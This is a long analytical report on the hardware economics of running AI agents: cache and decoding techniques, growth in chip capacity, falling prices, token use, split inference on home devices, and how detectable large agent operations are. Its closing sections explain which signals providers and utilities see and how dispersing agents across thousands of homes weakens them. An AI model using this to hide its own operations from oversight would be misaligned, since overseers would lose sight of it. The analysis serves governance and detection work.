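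**Sparse cache reading** keeps the whole cache but reads only the parts that seem relevant. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, picks out 2,048 earlier tokens for each new one, however long the context is. At 100,000 tokens of context, that is about 2 per cent of the cache. DeepSeek cut its API prices by more than half when it released the model. Compared with the previous version, the model's score fell from 80.7 to 79.9 per cent on GPQA Diamond and from 21.7 to 19.8 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Its score rose from 38.5 to 40.1 per cent on BrowseComp, which tests agents that search the web.

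On the example server, reading so little of each cache would raise the speed of 65 agents from 34 tokens a second to about 50. It wouldn't make room for a 66th, because the model might use any part of the cache for the next token, so all of it has to stay in memory. The index that the model uses to find the relevant tokens also takes up a little memory.

In **speculative decoding**, a small model drafts tokens and the main model checks them. This keeps the main model's quality, because it rejects any tokens that don't fit its own predictions. Epoch AI estimates that good implementations triple the speed of writing at a given number of users. Total output rises by less, because drafting doesn't speed up reading new text.

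Checking several tokens at once takes more arithmetic, so drafting helps only while memory bandwidth is the bottleneck. Drafting also lowers the number of users at which arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. An actor with a few agents that need to be fast therefore gains more from drafting than one who has already filled a server.

Operators combine these techniques, and published gains often include several at once. NVIDIA reports that the GB300 runs up to twenty times as many agents per megawatt as the H200, and attributes this to the links between 72 chips, number formats as small as 4 bits, and software that spreads a model's experts across the rack. Multiplying that result by a separate gain from quantization would count the benefit of smaller number formats twice.

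None of the techniques reduces the need for ordinary processors to run the agents' tools. According to Quartz, the chipmaker AMD reports that systems for agents are moving towards one ordinary processor per AI chip, from one for every four or eight in systems built for chatbots. AMD sells both kinds and benefits from that message, but the trend makes sense because if each AI chip can support more agents, those agents need more ordinary processors to run their tools.

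### How quickly hardware capacity is growing

Two factors in the formula, the number of chips and their capacity, depend on hardware. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, the world's agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. On average, each unit of computing power could therefore support nearly 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* gives the growth figure of 4.6 a 90 per cent range of 4.2 to 5.1. The range reflects only uncertainty about how many chips of each kind companies shipped, not uncertainty about the index itself. Epoch AI also estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips has been growing 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. Its May analysis gives a lower figure, 3.4-fold, because arithmetic, the slower-growing resource, would eventually limit capacity.

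The growth will probably slow. Much of the recent growth came from replacing Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H200, with Blackwell. Blackwell's B300 and GB300 provided about 47 per cent of all agentic capacity by mid-2026. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, a smaller increase than in the total stock. If yearly additions keep growing at that rate, the stock would grow about 3.6-fold over the following year.

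Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also reports that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024, or grown about 2.5-fold a year. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its Rubin chips.

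OpenAI tripled the electrical capacity of its data centres in 2024 and again in 2025, and its computing power grew about fourfold a year. Better chips therefore added about a third to the computing power of each megawatt every year, while most of the growth came from building more capacity. An actor that keeps the same chips gets neither gain and can run more agents only by changing the model or the software.

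### Why prices fall faster than hardware needs

Prices are much easier to observe than the amount of hardware a company uses. In *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026), Roodman and Emberson of Epoch AI tracked the lowest price at which any available model reached a given score on a test. That price fell about 47 per cent a quarter over three years, or about 13-fold a year, according to Stewart.

The study measures the cost of answering a question, so it accounts for models that write longer answers. In an earlier estimate, Epoch AI used the price per token and found that it fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score to be matched. On a set of PhD-level science questions, the price of matching GPT-4 fell 40-fold a year. Price per token can exaggerate progress, because a cheap model may need many more tokens to reach the same score.

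The newer study covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Costs fell 39 to 43 per cent a quarter for game puzzles and 50 to 52 per cent for mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. At those rates, costs would fall about 7-fold to 19-fold in a year. Developers may have trained their models to do well on familiar tests. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports that costs fell more slowly on tests with randomised elements, which are harder to prepare for. Benchmark questions are also far shorter than most agents' tasks, so the price of agent work may have fallen at a different rate.

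The cost of an AI ability falls about 66 per cent a quarter when the ability is new and 32 per cent a quarter after two years, or 75-fold and a little under 5-fold a year. This is probably because the first company to offer an ability can charge extra until competitors catch up, an explanation the Hindustan Times article attributes to Roodman and Emberson. Tom's Hardware suggests the pattern could mean AI progress is slowing, but the two rates compare the same ability at different ages, so both can stay constant while new abilities keep arriving.

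In that case, part of the early fall in price comes from lower profit and doesn't let a chip run any more agents. A provider might also sell below cost to win customers, or run its models more efficiently without lowering its prices.

OpenAI's price cuts in July 2026 show how hard it is to tell these causes apart. The company cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its range, by 80 per cent and that of the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra by 20 per cent. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI said its larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had made the cuts possible by helping to balance the load between servers and finding calculations that the chips could do in advance, do in parallel or skip. Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* instead emphasises competition from cheap Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Google had also introduced cheaper models just over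 a week earlier.

Efficiency gains probably explain only part of Luna's price cut. If they explained all of it, each chip could now produce five times as many Luna tokens. The kind of improvements OpenAI describes should also help Terra, but its price fell much less. A small model may gain more from better software, but competition among cheap models probably explains much of the difference.

In Roodman and Emberson's study, matching the GPQA Diamond score of an o3 model from early 2025 cost $0.30 a question at the time and $0.0004 with Luna, a 750-fold fall in about a year and a half. If the second figure uses Luna's reduced price, a single price cut accounts for a factor of five.

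In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the part of the fall in price that comes from better models and software. Using the cost of running whole benchmarks, they found that the price of a given level of performance was falling 5- to 10-fold a year. They then looked only at open-weight models, which any company can serve, so competition should keep prices close to costs. They also divided out the falling price of hardware. On GPQA Diamond, the remaining improvement was 3.22-fold a year, with a 90 per cent range of 1.54 to 6.75, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

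That work compares the result with measurements of training, which count operations directly and so aren't affected by profit margins. Across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance fell about 2.7-fold a year, halving every 8.4 months. For image recognition, it fell about 2.5-fold a year, halving every nine months. Training a model differs from running one, but these similar rates make a threefold annual gain in inference more believable than a 13-fold one.

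Hardware prices account for another part of the fall. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) fits a trend to data centre chip prices in which the cost of a given 16-bit computing speed falls about 30 per cent a year. The fall is about 41 per cent a year when the calculation uses the lower-precision formats that newer chips support. At these rates, the same money buys 1.4 to 1.7 times as much computing speed each year as it did the year before.

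Together, better models, better software and cheaper chips would cut the price of a given level of performance about 4.6- to 5.4-fold a year. A 13-fold fall requires a further factor of about 2.4 to 2.8, which could come from lower profit margins, subsidies or models trained to do well on the benchmarks. This split is rough because the studies cover different periods and benchmarks. If the top of the estimated range for models and software is right, those improvements alone would account for most of the fall.

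Different actors benefit from different causes of the fall in price. A customer who buys tokens gets the full price reduction, whatever its cause. A company that buys its own chips benefits from cheaper hardware and better models. An actor with a fixed set of chips benefits only from better models and software. On Gundlach and colleagues' central estimate, these improvements would let it do about three times as much work of a given difficulty each year as the year before.

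Even a customer gains little by staying with the same model. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a quality-adjusted price index, found that the median price change across 203 models was zero between July and August 2026. One month is a short period, and individual prices can change sharply, as they did with OpenAI's cuts. But the finding is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' results. The price of a task falls mainly because newer models can do it for less, so a company whose agents depend on one model has to switch to benefit.

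### Why agents need more tokens

The fourth factor in the formula has changed to the disadvantage of actors who run agents. Quartz reports that an April 2026 study by researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found that programming tasks done by agents used 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary chat or reasoning about code. Taken at face value, an increase of that size would cancel out almost three years of 13-fold annual price falls.

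The hardware an agent needs grows more slowly than its token count, because most of those tokens are cached text that it sends again in every round. Suppose each round adds 2,000 tokens. After 40 rounds, the agent has sent the model 1.64 million tokens, of which only 80,000 were new. After 80 rounds, it has sent about 6.5 million, of which 160,000 were new. Doubling the rounds therefore roughly quadruples the token count but only doubles the new text.

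The Stanford study also found that total token use could differ 30-fold between runs of the same task. An operator who plans for average use will sometimes have a few agents that use far more capacity than the rest. To leave room for them, the operator has to run fewer agents the rest of the time.

Better results also often take more tokens. On Razavi-Bench, Gemini 4 Carbon had the top score and generated about 3.5 times as many tokens per answer as Gemini 4 Argon, at the same price per token. The cheapest way to get about 88 per cent of the marks cost less than $3 for all 150 answers. Getting about 95 per cent cost around $8, and reaching the top score, 3.5 points higher, cost another $20. For the price of one set of answers at the top score, an actor could buy about nine sets at 88 per cent.

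The philosopher Toby Ord argues that recent AI progress relies increasingly on spending more to run models. Developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task, and much of the benefit comes from teaching models to use longer reasoning well. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often need more steps, which an actor has to pay for every time. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but each new agent adds its own running costs. Epoch AI also argues that the burden is temporary for any particular task, because the cost of a given ability falls quickly once a model has it.

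In Gundlach and colleagues' data, about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond coincided with higher spending on running the models. Replacing agents with better ones can therefore take much more of an actor's hardware, which a chart of rising scores doesn't show.

Cheaper tokens also encourage people to use more of them. Epoch AI points out that efficiency makes new uses worth paying for, as well as lowering the cost of existing ones. OpenAI's researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently been doubling about once a month. That pace can't last, since a year of it would mean a 4,000-fold increase, but it shows how much capacity even one company's staff can use.

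Goldman Sachs expects the world's token use to grow 24-fold between 2026 and 2030, while daily queries rise from 5 billion to 23 billion. If both forecasts are right, the average query in 2030 will use about five times as many tokens as in 2026. Extra demand can raise the rent on a chip, as it did during the shortage of 2026, though it doesn't reduce the number of agents the chip can run. For an actor on a fixed budget, higher rents can cancel efficiency gains just as longer tasks do.

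### Fixed ability and the frontier

Forecasts of cheap, abundant agents are often about agents that can do a particular job to a particular standard, while warnings about rising costs are often about agents that use the best model available at the time, which changes every few months.

The limit on the number of agents of a fixed ability is rising quickly. If the world's agentic capacity grows 4.6-fold a year, and better models and software cut the hardware needed for a given job 3.2-fold a year, the number of these agents that the world's chips can run grows about 15-fold a year. The range of estimates for models and software gives growth of about 7- to 31-fold. The 15-fold estimate is probably somewhat too high, because both factors may include the same gains from 4-bit numbers and because growth in capacity is slowing. It also assumes that progress on science questions carries over to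 agents' work. Even at 7.5-fold a year, half the estimate, the number of agents would grow more than 50-fold in two years.

For agents at the frontier, the calculation divides the growth in capacity by the growth in what each agent uses:

**growth in frontier agents = growth in capacity ÷ growth in capacity used per frontier agent**

If the newest agents each need three times as much capacity as those of a year earlier, 4.6-fold growth in hardware supports only about 1.5 times as many agents. If they need five times as much, the number falls despite that growth.

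Evidence about that second quantity is mixed. Frontier models don't always cost more per token than the models they replace. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4o was four to six times cheaper than GPT-4 at launch, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost half as much as Claude 2. In 2026, Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 with a more capable model at the same price. Such prices are weak evidence about hardware, and a model with the same price per token can still write several times as many tokens. No published estimate isolates the yearly change in the hardware a typical frontier agent needs, so it remains uncertain whether that amount is rising or falling.

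Slightly older abilities can cost much less than the newest ones. Kimi K2.6 roughly matched GPT-5 about eight months after GPT-5's release. It cost $4 per million output tokens, while GPT-5.5, the newer model OpenAI was selling by then, cost 7.5 times as much. An actor satisfied with GPT-5's ability could use Kimi K2.6, but one who wanted the best model still had to pay frontier prices. OpenAI's margin may explain part of the gap. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half the price of its models, while Moonshot, Kimi's developer, charges close to cost. Even then, GPT-5.5 would need nearly four times as much spending on hardware per token.

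Large developers can buy more chips to run frontier agents. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Each time a better model appears, an actor with a fixed budget must choose between running many more agents at last year's level of capability and running perhaps no more than before at the new level.

Which limit matters depends on the job. Once a model can reliably spot errors in invoices, every later efficiency gain lets a firm that checks invoices run more agents. Nearly two thirds of the questions on Razavi-Bench have reached this stage, and models answer them reliably for about a cent each. A laboratory trying to make discoveries before its rivals has less use for last year's agents, even if it can run many of them.

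Open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cyber ability by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI. An attacker looking for organisations that haven't fixed old flaws can wait that long and then run many cheap agents. A defender facing attackers with the newest model may need equally capable agents immediately, and could then afford far fewer of them.

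## Running agents on many separate devices

An actor could run open-weight models outside a data centre, on graphics cards in gaming computers, on laptops or on phones. Each device can run its own copy of a small model, or several devices can share a large one, with each holding some of its layers (split inference). An agent with its own small model can produce text without a network, but it is limited to that model's abilities. Split inference gives agents a more capable model but makes them slow, because every token has to pass through all the devices.

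### What fits on one device

A model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 15 GB at 4 bits per weight. A 24 GB graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, then has 9 GB left, of which the software needs perhaps 2 GB. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model in Jaiswal and colleagues' tests, stores about 98 KB of cache per token, so the remaining 7 GB holds about 71,000 tokens. The agents in those tests used nearly 7 GB each on average, so the card has room for one.

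The same calculation for other devices, with weights at 4 bits, gives these limits:

| Device | Memory left for the model | Model | Weights | Room for context | Agents with 30,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics card, 24 GB | 22 GB | 30 billion parameters | 15 GB | 71,000 tokens | 2 |
| Graphics card, 32 GB | 30 GB | 30 billion | 15 GB | 153,000 tokens | 5 |
| Ordinary laptop, 16 GB | 10 GB | 8 billion | 4 GB | 41,000 tokens | 1 |
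| Phone, 12 GB | 5 GB | 4 billion | 2 GB | 20,000 tokens | 0 |

The second column is an assumption about how much memory the operating system and other programs leave free. The laptop and phone rows use the dimensions of Alibaba's smaller Qwen3 models, which need about 147 KB of cache per token. Storing the cache at 8 bits would let the same memory hold twice as much context, and the phone could then hold one agent. The phone's battery stores about 19 watt-hours, which a chip drawing 5 watts would use up in less than four hours.

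The most expensive laptops have far more memory. A MacBook Pro with 128 GB could hold about 35 agents with 30,000-token contexts on the 30-billion-parameter model. But it reads memory at only about 0.6 terabytes a second, so if all 35 agents wrote at once, each would produce about five tokens a second. The 24 GB card reads about 1 terabyte a second, and each of its two agents could produce about 120 tokens a second.

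### How well small models work as agents

*Agentic Performance at the Edge* (Wang and Woisetschläger, 2026) tested agents running on models meant for edge devices, which are computers near where data is produced, such as a factory controller. It used models from three families, Qwen, Phi and Mistral, and 60 tasks from ITBench, a benchmark about running computer systems. In 25 tasks, the agent had to find which service had caused an unexpected rise in a cloud bill. In the other 35, it had to trace a fault using logs, alerts and a map of how the system's parts connect. Agents could make one tool call at a time and take at most 12 steps. Every model got the same instructions and attempted the tasks three times.

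The best models averaged 33.9 per cent. On the billing tasks, the top scores were around 56 to 63 per cent, depending on the model family and the experiment. On the fault tasks, they were about 6 to 10 per cent, because the agent had to combine evidence from several sources. A firm could therefore find small agents useful for checking cloud bills but nearly useless for diagnosing outages.

Larger models weren't reliably better. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for programming scored as well as the versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and finished a task in 1.45 seconds on average, compared with 6.22 seconds for the 32-billion-parameter version. For work like this, an actor could use much cheaper devices without losing accuracy.

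About 90 per cent of the Qwen models' failures were wrong answers from agents that had finished running normally. An actor with a thousand of these agents would need some way to tell good answers from bad, which could take more effort than running the agents. Phi models more often hit tool errors or ran out of steps, which software can detect automatically.

All the tests ran on an RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card used in place of edge hardware. A smaller device running the same weights at the same precision should get the same scores but take longer. An ordinary laptop has roughly a fifteenth of the card's memory bandwidth, so the 7-billion-parameter model might take about 20 seconds per task. The Qwen programming models appear to be from late 2024, and newer models of the same size would probably score higher.

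### How long frontier abilities take to reach home hardware

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that anyone with an RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB of memory that cost less than $2,500, could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists no newer figure for consumer hardware. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, the lag was six months on Artificial Analysis' index, seven on two sets of exam-style questions, and twelve on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

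For example, the July 2025 version of Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' index, about the same as OpenAI's o1 from December 2024 (52). GPT-5, the best model when it came out that August, scored much higher, at 69.

The lag is shorter when open-weight models can be any size. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed closed models by an average of four months, a gap similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It reported in its June 2026 newsletter that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Both lags are measured from the best closed models, so the six to twelve months include these four. If the older estimate of six to twelve months still holds, models small enough for one gaming card take another two to eight months to match what the best open-weight models could already do on a server.

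The lag for agents is probably longer than 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, and the long lag on LMArena fits that concern. The tests also mostly use short questions. A card that can match last year's best model on them may lack the memory for the context of an agent that works for hours. Phones and ordinary laptops, which hold much smaller models, must lag further.

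### Why splitting a model slows each agent

In split inference, each device holds a run of consecutive layers and the part of every agent's cache that belongs to them. A token's intermediate results go from one device to the next until the last layer has processed them. The model can't start the next token until it knows this one, so the delays add up:

**time per token = computing time on all devices + network delay between all devices**

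With ten devices and 30 milliseconds for each transfer, including the one back to the start, the network alone takes 300 milliseconds per token. One agent therefore gets at most about 3.3 tokens a second, however fast the devices are. A 500-token reply takes 150 seconds, compared with 15 seconds on the example server with eight H200s. If each round also includes 15 seconds of tool use, a 40-round task takes 110 minutes instead of 20.

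During those delays, the devices can work on other agents' tokens. How many agents they can serve then depends largely on how much data their connections can carry. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, put typical home connections at 20 to 500 megabits a second. In LLaMA-30B, the older model they used for most of their tests, the intermediate results for one token are about 13 KB. A connection of 20 megabits a second can therefore carry the results for about 188 tokens a second, enough for 56 agents each writing 3.3 tokens a second.

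Agents read more than they write, though, and the text they read also has to pass through every device. An agent that reads 2,000 new tokens and writes 500 in each round occupies each connection for about 13 seconds of a nearly three-minute round, so only about 13 such agents can share the chain. Published tests of split inference mostly measure writing, so they overstate how well it suits agents.

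### What tests of split inference found

The best-known early experiment is Petals, a system that lets volunteers run a large model together. A user's computer first finds a chain of servers that together hold all the model's layers, then sends its text through them (*Petals*, 2022). Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues tested it in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023), running BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, on 14 servers in Europe and North America. It produced 0.83 tokens a second, so a 500-token reply would take about ten minutes. That was still more than four times the best possible speed of one graphics card fetching the weights from ordinary memory.

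Their controlled tests separate the effect of the network from that of slow hardware. Three A100 chips in one machine produced 2.46 tokens a second. Three chips in separate servers produced 1.71 when a round trip between them took less than 5 milliseconds, and 1.23 when it took 100 milliseconds and the connections were slower.

In the same tests, a chain produced more tokens in total when it served several users at once. Ten RTX 3090 gaming cards on a fast network gave a single user 1.65 tokens a second. With ten users, each got 1.17, so the total rose about sevenfold. On slower connections with a 100-millisecond round trip, each of the ten users got only 0.34.

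Later systems get more output from the devices by planning which layers each one runs. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) ran Qwen3-32B on seven gaming cards in separate data centres, with an average delay of 10 milliseconds between machines. It uses as few devices as possible for each copy of the model and keeps each copy within one region, because an extra transfer usually adds more time than an extra device saves. The seven cards together completed up to 0.43 requests a second, which would be about 110 tokens a second at 250 tokens per reply.

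Chen and colleagues' system, BloomBee, ran LLaMA-30B at 108 tokens a second on three cards in California, New Jersey and Canada. It was serving 32 requests at once, so each got about 3.4 tokens a second. Petals reached 89 tokens a second on the same machines. Most of BloomBee's advantage came from dividing the requests into smaller groups, so that a card could compute for one group while sending the results of another.

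These results are respectable for overnight work such as summarising documents, which Chen and colleagues had in mind, but less encouraging for agents. The requests in BloomBee's main tests were only 128 tokens long, and agents' contexts are often hundreds of times longer. The cost is also high. At the $0.56 per card per hour that Chen and colleagues use in their cost comparison, 108 tokens a second comes to about $4.30 per million tokens. Ornn estimates $0.12 to $0.35 for fully occupied data centre chips. The two figures are for different models, but the gap is at least twelvefold, which is too large for that to matter much.

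Drafting several tokens ahead should speed up generation, because the devices can check a whole draft in one trip through the network. Cunningham (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, tested this with two small models, each split between a local card and a cloud server about 80 milliseconds away. Each trip produced only 1.2 to 1.3 accepted tokens on average, and the 7-billion-parameter model ran at about 9 tokens a second with drafting and about 8 without.

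The route made more difference. One cloud company sent all traffic for its Texas servers through Virginia, which raised the round trip to between 200 and 400 milliseconds and cut the speed to 1.2 tokens a second. Another company's direct connection to Texas allowed 11 to 17 tokens a second.

Drafting is also poorly suited to serving many agents together, because every drafted token adds to the data that each connection has to carry. With 32 requests at once, drafting raised BloomBee's output by 12.5 per cent inside a data centre, but over connections of 250 megabits a second it lowered output from 95 tokens a second to 75.

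### One server or 47 graphics cards

A server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB of memory, exactly as much as 47 RTX 4090s. If both run the 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits and every agent has a context of 30,000 tokens, the calculated limits are:

| | Eight H200s | 47 RTX 4090s in separate homes |
|---|---|---|
| Memory taken up by copies of the weights | 120 GB | 705 GB |
| Agents that fit | 296 | 94 |
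| Total output, tokens a second | 11,600 | 11,400 |
| Speed of each agent, tokens a second | 39 | 121 |
| Power draw of the chips at full load | 5.6 kilowatts | 21 kilowatts |
| Energy per token | 0.5 joules | 1.9 joules |

The gaming cards and the server produce nearly the same total output because the cards together have slightly more memory bandwidth. But each card has to store its own copy of the weights, which takes up most of its memory, so the cards run only a third as many agents as the server, where 37 agents share the copy on each H200. The cards also use nearly four times as much energy per token. This difference grows when contexts are shorter, because the server can then serve even more agents each time it reads the weights.

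Using separate devices is a much greater handicap when the model is large. Most layers of DeepSeek-V3 take up about 11.5 GB each at 8 bits, so a 24 GB card can hold only one and still have room for a cache. The model has 58 such layers and therefore needs at least 58 cards, although 47 have enough total memory for the weights and dozens of agents. At 30 milliseconds per transfer, an agent would get about one token every 1.7 seconds, compared with 34 tokens a second on the server. Storing the weights at 4 bits would let three layers fit on each card, though the model's quality might suffer. A chain of 20 cards could then give an agent about 1.7 tokens a second.

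A long chain of computers is also unreliable. If each of 58 home computers is available 99 per cent of the time, all of them are available together only 56 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent each, the figure is 5 per cent. If each computer instead runs its own small model, switching off one computer stops only the agents on it.

To handle failures, Petals has several servers hold each part of the model, which takes extra memory. The user's computer also keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each server. If a server drops out, the user's computer sends that copy to a replacement, which rebuilds the lost cache. Borzunov and colleagues tested this with a smaller model on four cards, generating 1,024 tokens while one transfer in a thousand failed. Their method ran at 7.76 tokens a second, compared with 0.48 for ordinary software that restarted after each failure. When one transfer in a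 hundred failed, the ordinary software didn't finish within an hour.

Recovery takes longer for agents because their contexts are long. For one agent with a 100,000-token context on DeepSeek-V3, the copy needed to replace a single lost device is about 1.4 GB. Sending it takes nearly two minutes at 100 megabits a second, and the replacement device then has to process all of it.

Coordinating the devices takes little computation. Software by Tong and colleagues can reassign the layers of a model across 256 cards in less than 10 milliseconds, although the devices then have to load their new weights. Getting access to the machines is harder, because home computers are usually behind firewalls and their owners can switch them off or take them back at any time. The owners may also be able to see what the agents are doing. In Cunningham's tests, an attacker who saw only the intermediate results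 could recover about 59 per cent of the tokens when the user's own machine ran the first two layers, and about 35 per cent when it ran the first eight. An actor with confidential work would have to trust everyone whose device runs part of the model, or run more of the model on its own machines.

### What the world's devices add up to

Together, the world's computers and phones have enough memory for an enormous number of agents, but much of it is in pieces too small to use. A thousand phones with 5 GB free on each have 5,000 GB in total, which is as much as 14 copies of DeepSeek-V3 need at 4 bits. But most of that model's layers take up nearly 6 GB each at that precision, so none of the phones could hold even one of those layers.

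Even the devices that can run a useful model mostly belong to other people. Suppose there are 100 million gaming computers with 24 GB cards, a third of them are switched on at any moment, and half of those are idle. If one owner in 500 lets a company use their computer, the company gets about 33,000 cards at a time, which can run 67,000 agents with 30,000-token contexts. About 1,800 H200s could run just as many. For most companies, renting those chips would be far easier than persuading so many strangers and managing computers that keep connecting and disconnecting.

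Epoch AI points out that billions of people have access to models that run on a personal computer. If each person ran one agent, there would be billions of agents, even though no single actor controlled more than a few. The total is still relevant to estimating how many automated accounts websites will have to deal with, and to judging whether a government could restrict agents by regulating data centres.

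Small models are also improving quickly. According to Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article, the best open-weight model that could run on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory scored 10 on Artificial Analysis' index in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026. The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, which reads too much into an average of test scores. The newer model also fits only with much of it compressed to about 2 bits per weight, and the compressed copy may do worse than the original. Even so, the same laptop can now do much more than it could two years ago. *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, an essay on the spread of small models, predicts that the trend will go much further.

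Better small models also run on data centre chips, which can run more copies for the same energy. If an 8-billion-parameter model becomes good enough to handle customer complaints, a company with a hundred laptops can run a hundred agents, while one with a hundred H200s can run several thousand. Progress in small models therefore lets every actor run more agents, but data centres keep their advantage.

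Running agents on many separate devices matters most to actors who can't get data centre chips, who need agents to keep working without a connection, or who don't pay for the devices they use. A criminal group that has taken over other people's computers doesn't care that the machines use four times as much electricity, because the owners pay the bill. The number of agents it can run depends on how many suitable machines it can break into and how long it can use them before someone notices.

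## How visible large operations are when concentrated or spread out

A large group of agents leaves traces through its hardware, such as an order for chips or a large electricity bill, and through its activity, such as logging in to a website or sending messages. Moving the agents from one data centre to thousands of homes removes most of the hardware traces, but the agents still have to visit the same websites to do the same work.

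### What other people can see

| Signal | Who sees it | If agents run on many devices | If agents use many accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Manufacturers, dealers, customs officials | Much weaker, because many owners bought the devices separately | No change |
| Buildings and power | Electricity companies, planning officials, anyone with satellite images | Much weaker | No change |
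| Cloud-customer records | Cloud companies | Absent if the devices are outside the cloud | Weaker until the company links the accounts |
| Use of a provider's model | The company that serves the model | No change if the agents call that model, absent if each device runs its own | Weaker until the company links the accounts |
| Network traffic | Internet and cloud companies | Weaker at any one point, though split inference adds traffic | Little change |
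| Behaviour on websites and other services | The services' operators, their users, outside researchers | Little change | Weaker for each account, but common patterns remain |

A chip order shows how many agents a buyer could run, but the buyer may want the chips for training a model or forecasting the weather. A cloud company knows who is paying, how many chips the customer rents and for how long. It usually can't tell from those records what the customer is running.

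The company that serves a model can see how much each account uses it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of overseeing AI models in use, drawing on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. All four already count the tokens in each request for billing and can trace requests to an account. By default, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days and Google keeps its logs for 90, although some OpenAI customers can arrange to have none kept. No provider reports how much energy each request uses, so the paper rates per-request power monitoring as speculative.

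Network traffic is a weak sign of agents that call a provider's model. An agent that sends 25,000 tokens a minute transmits about 110 kilobytes of text a minute, so 10,000 of them need about 150 megabits a second, which one fast home connection could carry. Split inference produces much more traffic because the intermediate results for one token are thousands of times larger than its text.

Companies that could see signs of a large operation may have little reason to look for them. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) point out in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that fake accounts raise the usage figures that bring social media companies revenue. A model provider also earns money from every token a suspicious customer buys.

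### Ten thousand agents in one building or 5,000 homes

Suppose a server draws 10 kilowatts and runs 50 agents, or 200 watts per agent. Running 10,000 agents would then take 200 servers and 2 megawatts, not counting cooling. If all the servers were at one site, they would use about as much electricity there as 1,700 American homes.

The electricity company would know about this customer but might see nothing odd, because a 2-megawatt data centre is small, with about a thousandth of the capacity OpenAI reported for the end of 2025. The spending would attract more attention. With eight chips in each server, the operation needs 1,600 chips, which would cost about $54 million at the H100's release price. Renting 1,600 H200s at the $6.53 per chip per hour that Ornn reports would cost about $250,000 a day, and the cloud company would have a contract with whoever paid.

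An operation of 10,000 agents could also run on 5,000 gaming computers, with two agents on each 24 GB graphics card, as in the earlier comparison. The card draws about 450 watts at full load and the rest of the computer perhaps 150, so each agent takes about 300 watts. The whole operation would draw about 3 megawatts, 50% more than in the data centre, and the agents would run a much weaker model.

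No site in this second arrangement is conspicuous. Each computer adds about 430 kilowatt-hours a month, roughly half of what an American household uses. A householder would probably notice the increase on the bill, but the electricity companies would see 5,000 customers, perhaps in several countries, each with an increase that an electric car could explain.

Concentrating agents in one place makes very large operations visible to nearly everyone but does little to expose small ones. A million agents at 200 watts each draw 200 megawatts, which requires a large grid connection and cooling equipment that shows up in satellite images. Fifty agents draw 10 kilowatts and are hard to find from outside, even though they all run on one machine.

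Better hardware and software also make an operation of a given size harder to detect. At the rate a GB300 reached in Artificial Analysis' test, 10,000 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro would need about 174 chips and a quarter of a megawatt, an eighth of the power in the first example. Ansari argues more generally that a rule written to detect today's pattern of computing will miss the same abilities later, when they need less hardware.

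### How a common purpose links agents

Schroeder and colleagues explain that investigators try to identify coordinated accounts by looking for activity so similar that the accounts are unlikely to be independent. They don't have to prove that any one account is fake.

For example, suppose each of 20 people mentions a certain small company on one day in a hundred. If they choose their days independently, the chance that all 20 mention it today is 1 in 10⁴⁰. Anyone who sees this happen can be sure that the mentions have a common cause. An operator may have given all 20 the same instruction, or the company may have been on the news this morning.

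Detection research once focused on single accounts. It shifted to looking for coordination between accounts because sophisticated operations mix automated accounts with accounts run by people, according to *TeleTwin* (2026), which describes a simulation of the messaging service Telegram for testing detection methods. Language models have strengthened the case for that shift. In an earlier simulation that *TeleTwin* cites, detectors trained on older kinds of bots became less accurate when language models ran the accounts.

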